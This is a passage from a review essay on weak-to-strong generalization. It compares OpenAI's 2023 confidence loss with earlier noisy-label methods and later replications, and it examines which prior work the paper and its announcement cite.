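The fixed weights made almost no difference. With 80% of the labels randomized, individual weights and rounding together prevented most of the decline. But much of this gain could have come from early stopping. The network trained with the ordinary loss reached 67.8% at its best epoch, which is higher than the best method's final 64.2% but lower than that method's peak of 71.7%.

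The approach also works only if wrong labels have different losses from correct ones. On Clothing1M, a set of shopping photographs with real label errors, Arazo and colleagues found that a pretrained network fitted the errors within one epoch, which limited what their noise model could detect. They attribute this partly to the structure of the errors. A small language model's errors also have structure, so the 2019 weighting might not have suited the 2023 experiment, even though the 2019 formula is more refined.

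### Discarding the labels and balancing the classes

*Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that replaces the given labels altogether with the network's own predictions. Tanaka and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs at a high learning rate, which kept it from memorizing the labels. They then began replacing every label with the average of the network's recent predictions. After 200 epochs they trained the network again from scratch on the resulting labels. They criticized Reed and colleagues for keeping the noisy labels to the end, which lowers accuracy when many labels are wrong.

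A network that writes its own labels can satisfy them by putting everything in one class. Tanaka and colleagues prevented this with a prior on class balance, which they credit to still earlier work. It adds the penalty

$$\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{\bar s_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the expected share of class $j$ and $\bar s_j$ is the average probability that the network gives to that class in a batch. With two equally common classes, the penalty is zero if the network's average is even, and about 0.51 if it gives 90% to one class.

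Arazo and colleagues adopted this penalty when they combined their weights with *mixup*, which trains on blends of two images. Without the penalty, the network could drift toward a single class at high noise levels. With 80% of the labels randomized, the combination scored 86.6% at the end of training.

The half-and-half threshold of 2023 solves the same problem more bluntly. It forces each batch to split evenly, whereas the older penalty only discourages imbalance. The table compares the main ingredients:

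| Method | Weight on the student's own prediction | Prediction rounded | Prior on class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues, soft | 0.05 | No | No |
| Reed and colleagues, hard | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Tanaka and colleagues | 1, once relabeling starts | Not in most experiments | Yes |
| Arazo and colleagues | Different for each example | In the better version | Yes, with mixup |
| Burns and colleagues | Rises from 0 to 0.5 or 0.75 | Yes | Yes, as an even split |

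The gradual rise also had a forerunner, since Reed and colleagues had suggested learning a schedule for $\beta$ as future work.

### Remedies that did not carry over

Burns and colleagues tried several other established remedies for bad labels, with mostly negative results. They tuned these methods only lightly, so a failure here does not rule a method out.

Generalized cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018 to limit the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts, was no better than ordinary cross-entropy. Adding random errors to the weak labels made students imitate their supervisors less well early in training but did not improve the students' final results. Weight decay, dropout and weight averaging did not significantly improve results either.

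The team trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor labeled most confidently. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%, probably because discarding at least four fifths of the data is worthwhile only if it removes many errors.

The team also had students rephrase their own training questions, then penalized them for answering the two versions differently. This is close to the consistency penalty in the theorem of Wei and colleagues, with paraphrases as neighbors. It did not improve results on the language datasets they tried. Perhaps the large models already answered paraphrases consistently, or the supervisor made the same errors on both versions, so consistency could not correct them.

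### The loss in smaller models

In EleutherAI's replication with smaller, openly available models, the confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. If each dataset were a coin toss, a count that high would come up about 1.3% of the time. Statistical tests that also account for the size of each difference gave weaker evidence (p = 0.135 and 0.079), so the confidence loss must have done worse by a fairly large margin on some of the other five datasets.

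EleutherAI tried alternatives such as an entropy penalty and a rule that skipped examples on which the student was already confident, but none was convincingly better. The group also let a trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process, but performance did not consistently improve. EleutherAI points out that after many such rounds, a student might settle on whatever answers come most naturally to it, even if they are unrelated to the task.

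These results are consistent with those of Burns and colleagues. EleutherAI roughly estimates that its two models fall in a part of the 2023 range where the confidence loss also made little difference. The evidence for a large gain at the widest gaps between supervisor and student still comes mainly from OpenAI's private models.

### When the student should overrule its supervisor

The confidence loss gives the student's answer the same weight on every example, whether or not that answer is likely to be correct. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) instead trains the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. (This is a different Lang from the one whose work on expansion appeared earlier.) If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted toward the labels of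 similar questions.

With Qwen-14B as the student, they measured these values of PGR:

| Supervisor and dataset | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science questions (SciQ) | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2, reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2, commonsense reading (CosmosQA) | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 41% |
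| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 45% |

BoolQ is the best available example of the confidence loss failing. The GPT-2 supervisor scored 64.9% and a naively finetuned student scored 65.9%, so the student had almost no advantage for the loss to increase. With the confidence loss, the student fell to 62.2%, below its supervisor. With the better supervisor, the same loss raised PGR on BoolQ by 15 points. The student may have confidently reinforced its own mistakes, which would explain the drop, but the scores don't measure its confidence.

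The wide gap between GPT-2 and Qwen-14B did not protect the student on BoolQ. The deciding factor seems to be how well the student does on the task early in training, and a large student usually, but not always, does well.

The selective method isn't a direct replacement for the confidence loss, because it learns to estimate the student's knowledge from other datasets with correct labels, which the confidence loss doesn't need during training. Still, the comparison suggests that varying $\alpha$ between examples could improve on using a single value for all of them, as Arazo and colleagues had argued in 2019.

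*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) deals with the same choice from the supervisor's side. It trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each weak label is correct. It trains this network on one dataset with correct answers, applies it to others in the same format, and keeps only the labels the network rates highest.

In one test on general-knowledge questions, the supervisor was OLMo2-1B, with 43.1% accuracy, and the student OLMo2-13B:

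| Training examples for the student | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Random selection, weak labels | 74.7% |
| Supervisor most confident, weak labels | 75.1% |
| Chosen by the trust function, weak labels | 80.9% |
| Same number, correct labels | 81.2% |

Selecting by the supervisor's confidence gave results within 0.4 points of random selection for all eight students in this comparison, which fits the limited success of confidence filtering in 2023. Selecting by confidence worked better when the supervisor first saw five worked examples, which brought this student to 77.9%, so the quality of the confidence estimate matters.

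Uzunoğlu and colleagues report their results as "recovery", which resembles PGR but starts from the student's accuracy before finetuning instead of the supervisor's accuracy. Random selection had a recovery of only 12%, but its PGR would be 83%, because the student was already 31 points more accurate than its supervisor before finetuning. The paper's figures therefore aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones.

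The main comparison also does not include a student trained directly on the correct answers used to fit the trust function, so Zhu and colleagues' objection about clean validation data applies.

### A known loss with an unusually large effect

The confidence loss has a direct methodological precedent in the hard bootstrapping of Reed and colleagues, who published the same mixed target nine years earlier, also to let a network disagree with wrong labels. The work of Tanaka and colleagues is a partial precedent for the balancing rule, because they controlled the classes' average shares with a penalty rather than by splitting each batch.

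No precedent turned up for the separate claim that the gain is large at the widest gap between supervisor and student. None of these earlier experiments had a weak model supervising a much larger pretrained one, so they could not show how the benefit changes with that gap. In the 2019 comparison, giving the student's own predictions a fixed weight looked nearly useless on random errors. The large effect appeared only when the student was a very capable pretrained model and its own answers received up to three quarters of the weight.

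## What the 2023 paper and its successors cited

Citations show which works a paper's authors acknowledged, and their place in the text usually shows what for. They can't show influence, because people cite papers they found late and leave out ideas they absorbed years earlier. They also have no bearing on who had an idea first.

The 2023 paper cites a good deal of older research, but it credits earlier methods more reliably than earlier observations and omits some of the experiments closest to its findings.

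### The survey of related work

In their related work section, directly after the introduction, Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong learning "a special type of weakly supervised learning", which means learning from unreliable labels. They cite Snorkel, a rule-based system by Ratner and colleagues, as an example of weakly supervised learning, and a 2022 survey by Song and colleagues for the literature on noisy labels.

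They then list three groups of remedies for noisy labels: bootstrapping, losses that tolerate wrong labels, and models of the noise itself. The paper does not cite the experiments by Zhang, Arpit, Rolnick and their colleagues, which measured how training on wrong labels affects networks.

In the next paragraph, on student-teacher training, Burns and colleagues name Furlanello and Xie as the closest earlier cases. They credit both with considering students at least as capable as their teachers, but don't mention that those students outperformed their teachers.

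Burns and colleagues explicitly cite the result of Wei and colleagues only in the appendix on the confidence loss, where they credit it and another 2020 paper with showing that self-training can reduce a supervisor's bias. In the main text, they write that it isn't obvious why students should outperform their supervisors. That is compatible with the cited proof that students can, because the proof relies on a consistency penalty that naive finetuning lacks. But someone who read only the main text would not learn that any theory existed.

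Two of the paper's citations could mislead readers about what it credits. Burns and colleagues cite Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika for the claim that pretraining on large, varied data helps models cope with data unlike their training data. They don't mention that the same 2019 work measured how much pretraining reduces the harm from wrong labels, a result much closer to the 2023 explanation. They cite Chen, Kornblith and colleagues only as an inspiration for their consistency penalty on rephrased questions, not for the finding that larger pretrained networks need fewer labels.

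The survey also covers *debiasing*, the study of how to learn from data with a systematic slant. Burns and colleagues describe a weak supervisor's errors as a bias caused by its lack of ability. Most debiasing research deals with known biases, such as lower accuracy on minority groups. Burns and colleagues consider their problem particularly difficult because the form of a weak supervisor's bias is unknown.

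### Credit for particular findings

Burns and colleagues credit an earlier observation most clearly in their discussion of imitation, where they cite Stanton and Furlanello on the difficulty students have in matching their teachers.

The passages on early stopping and on types of error in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" cite no noisy-label research. This is weak evidence that the researchers didn't know of it, because authors seldom cite sources for what they regard as common knowledge. The passage on early stopping contrasts the paper's result with "classic overfitting" to particular training examples, so the researchers evidently expected readers to know about ordinary overfitting. The appendix on types of error calls it "trivial" to find errors that student models can overcome, and gives random noise as an example.

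The 2023 paper's main text cites Grandvalet and Bengio's 2004 method for the confidence loss. Reed and colleagues' 2014 loss is a closer match, but the main text lists it only among general methods for noisy labels, and the appendix connects it to the new loss. The paper cites no source for its rule that splits each batch evenly between the two answers, although Tanaka and colleagues had used a class-balance penalty for the same purpose.

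For example, citations can't settle where the balancing rule came from. The 2023 paper does cite Arazo and colleagues, who had adopted Tanaka's penalty. The OpenAI team could have got the idea from them or come up with it independently.

Burns and colleagues found that passing labels up through intermediate models helped in chess, and the sources they cite for this method are all from AI alignment. These include two proposals by Paul Christiano, from 2018 and 2019, for aligning models in small steps. Furlanello and Xie had each trained several generations of student models, but Burns and colleagues don't cite them for this method.

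The table sorts the main earlier works by what the 2023 paper cites them for. A work can appear in more than one row.

| Subject | Cited for the matching result or method | Cited only for something else | Not cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students more accurate than their labels | Wei and colleagues; Furlanello and colleagues and Xie and colleagues (for the setting) | Ratner and colleagues; Hinton and colleagues | Angluin and Laird; Blum and Mitchell; Balcan, Blum and Yang; Buciluă and colleagues; Urner and colleagues; Dehghani and colleagues; Yuan, Tay and colleagues; Das and Sanghavi; *Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision*; *Revisiting Self-Distillation* |
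| Overfitting and early stopping | – | – | Zhang, Bengio and colleagues; Arpit and colleagues; Nakkiran and colleagues; Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak; Liu, Razavian and colleagues; *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels*; *Weaker Than You Think* |
| Students that copy incompletely | Stanton and colleagues; Furlanello and colleagues | – | Nagarajan and colleagues |
| Equal accuracy, different errors | – | Frénay and Verleysen | Rolnick and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues; Priebe and colleagues |
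| Intermediate models | Christiano | Furlanello and colleagues; Xie and colleagues | Mirzadeh and colleagues; Kumar, Ma and Liang; *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*; *Generalized Weak Supervision for Neural Information Retrieval* |
| Confidence loss and other losses | Grandvalet and Bengio; Lee; Reed and colleagues; Arazo and colleagues; Zhang and Sabuncu | – | Tanaka and colleagues |
| Extra training on the text of the task | Dai and Le; Radford and colleagues | – | – |
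| Pretraining and wrong labels | – | Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika; Chen, Kornblith and colleagues | Tänzer and colleagues; *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*; Xue and colleagues; *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise* |
| What finetuning does to existing knowledge | Kirichenko and colleagues; the 2022 studies by Kumar, Wortsman, Awadalla and their colleagues | – | – |

Most of the rows with full credit concern techniques the team used or adapted. Three rows have nothing in the second column. Two of them, on early stopping and types of error, concern behavior the team observed in its own student models. The third concerns pretraining, the team's main explanation for its results.

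The long list of omissions in the first row is less serious than it looks, because some of those works are theory about problems quite unlike finetuning a language model, and no paper could cite every case of a student that beat its labels. The most significant omission is the paper by Dehghani and colleagues, because their student beat BM25 without any correct labels.

### The conference version

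For the 2024 conference version, Burns and colleagues shortened the survey of related work and moved it after the results. They cut the paragraph on debiasing and the comparison with a third-grader supervising a twelfth-grader. They also removed ten references, nine of them from the debiasing paragraph, and added five, all from 2023 or 2024. The table above applies to both versions.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* puts its discussion of imitation in an appendix for lack of space, and credits Stanton and Furlanello for their related observation only there. The main text reports that larger students agree less with their supervisors, although their greater capacity should in theory make copying easier. It cites no earlier work that observed this difficulty.

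The conference version credits earlier work more explicitly in one place. Its main text says it is known from prior work that prompting rivals finetuning in very large models, while the 2023 paper said only that its results were consistent with that work. Overall, though, the main text of the conference version covers less of the older research than the 2023 paper does.

### The announcement

Burns and colleagues name no earlier work on imperfect labels in OpenAI's public announcement. They present "a new research direction for superalignment", their term for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. They mention the confidence method, early stopping and bootstrapping without saying where they came from.

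The announcement's claim covers only alignment research, and announcements rarely have reference lists. Burns and colleagues make the same claim with more context in the 2023 paper, where they write that most earlier alignment research studied either superhuman models, through theory and toy problems, or people supervising the models of the day. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor so that they could run experiments on the harder problem of supervising superhuman models.

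The idea also had a forerunner within alignment. In *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra described in 2021, novices supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the result. Sam Bowman asked in the title of a 2022 post when researchers could test such methods without humans. Burns and colleagues credit sandwiching in the 2023 paper and write that their setup resembles it. So the direction was new mainly as a program of experiments with models as both supervisor and student. The announcement's wording leaves out both the alignment proposals and the machine learning research behind it.

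In the announcement, OpenAI also launched a $10 million grants program and said it was particularly interested in work on weak-to-strong generalization. This gave researchers a reason to present new work under the new name, even when it continued older research.

### Authors who had worked on the older questions

Pavel Izmailov, the second author of the 2023 paper, had co-written the 2021 study by Stanton and colleagues on why students fail to match their teachers. He had also co-written the 2023 work by Kirichenko and colleagues on biased labels and a 2018 paper on averaging weights, a technique the OpenAI team tried on its students.

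The 2023 paper lists Yining Chen as a primary author. The same name appears on both 2020 papers that the appendix cites for the claim that self-training reduces a supervisor's bias: the theory by Wei and colleagues, and a study of self-training on data with misleading cues. This is probably the same person, since the papers share a subject, but the matching name doesn't prove it.

In their acknowledgments, Burns and colleagues thank Ananya Kumar, who co-wrote the study of misleading cues, for technical insights, and Polina Kirichenko and Dan Hendrycks for comments on drafts. Hendrycks was the first author of the 2019 work on pretraining and label noise, so at least one person who read a draft knew that result, though the published 2023 paper doesn't mention it.

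"Rediscovery" is a poor word for much of the 2023 work because it implies that the authors didn't know the earlier results. Two years before, Izmailov, one of the authors, had helped publish the observation that students copy their teachers incompletely. The paper also names the earlier methods behind its confidence loss. "Rediscovery" hardly fits the general idea of a student that improves on its teacher, either.

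It could still apply to the findings on early stopping and on types of error. Neither Izmailov's earlier work nor the missing citations show whether he or anyone else on the team had read Arpit or Rolnick. In these cases, it is fairer to say that the team reported behavior related to earlier findings without citing them.

### What later papers connect to the older research

Burns and colleagues wrote that existing methods, such as those from semi-supervised learning, would be natural to try on their problem and could bring large gains. Several later papers connect the 2023 experiment with earlier research, usually to explain why a student can outperform its supervisor.

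*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* relates weak-to-strong generalization to the extensive literature on knowledge distillation. *Benign overfitting* means fitting noisy training data exactly and still predicting well on new data. The paper relies on a theory in which finetuning that barely changes a network's weights behaves like fitting a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's outputs at the start of finetuning. It cites twelve works from 2020 to 2023 for its mathematical setting, so the older research it draws on extends well beyond distillation.

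| Later work | Older research it draws on | Connection it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) | Co-training, self-training, distillation, labeling by rules | Traces students that beat their teachers back to 2006, and derives an old co-training bound as a special case |
| Charikar and colleagues (2024) | Theory of disagreement between classifiers | Relates the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor |
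| *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* | Distillation, linear models that fit noise exactly | Relates the topic as a whole to distillation |
| *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) | Born-again networks | Treats born-again training as a limiting case of the 2023 setup |
| *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) | Self-training, distillation | Cites the 2023 experiment together with older distillation work |

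Distillation and self-training come up most often. Lang and colleagues make the most specific connections, and rule-based labeling appears only in their row.

These five papers are a small, nonrandom sample. All are theoretical, and a theorist has to compare a new proof with earlier ones. Someone who tests a new training loss on language models has less reason to discuss work from before 2023, so the sample probably overstates how often later papers mention the older work.

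### Public criticism

No published criticism turned up that accused the 2023 paper of repeating known results, nor did any reply to such a charge. Someone may have raised the point in a peer review or on social media.

One critic on an AI safety forum questioned the analogy behind the experiment. The critic argued that many people would welcome a superhuman system that simply imitated the human preferences it was trained on, whereas the paper counts imitation as failure. The critic added that it wouldn't be sensible to train a system on ratings of actions the raters couldn't understand, and that it would be better to tell the system in general terms what people want.

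Another commenter pointed to the strong results from prompting with five examples and suspected that the models had already learned the tasks in pretraining. Burns and colleagues assume that people won't need to solve hard philosophical questions about human values before they align a superhuman research model. A third commenter replied that the model itself would probably need to solve such questions, called this a very difficult case of weak-to-strong generalization, and wasn't sure how anyone would know whether it had succeeded. These objections concern what the experiment can tell us about future systems, not whether its results were new.
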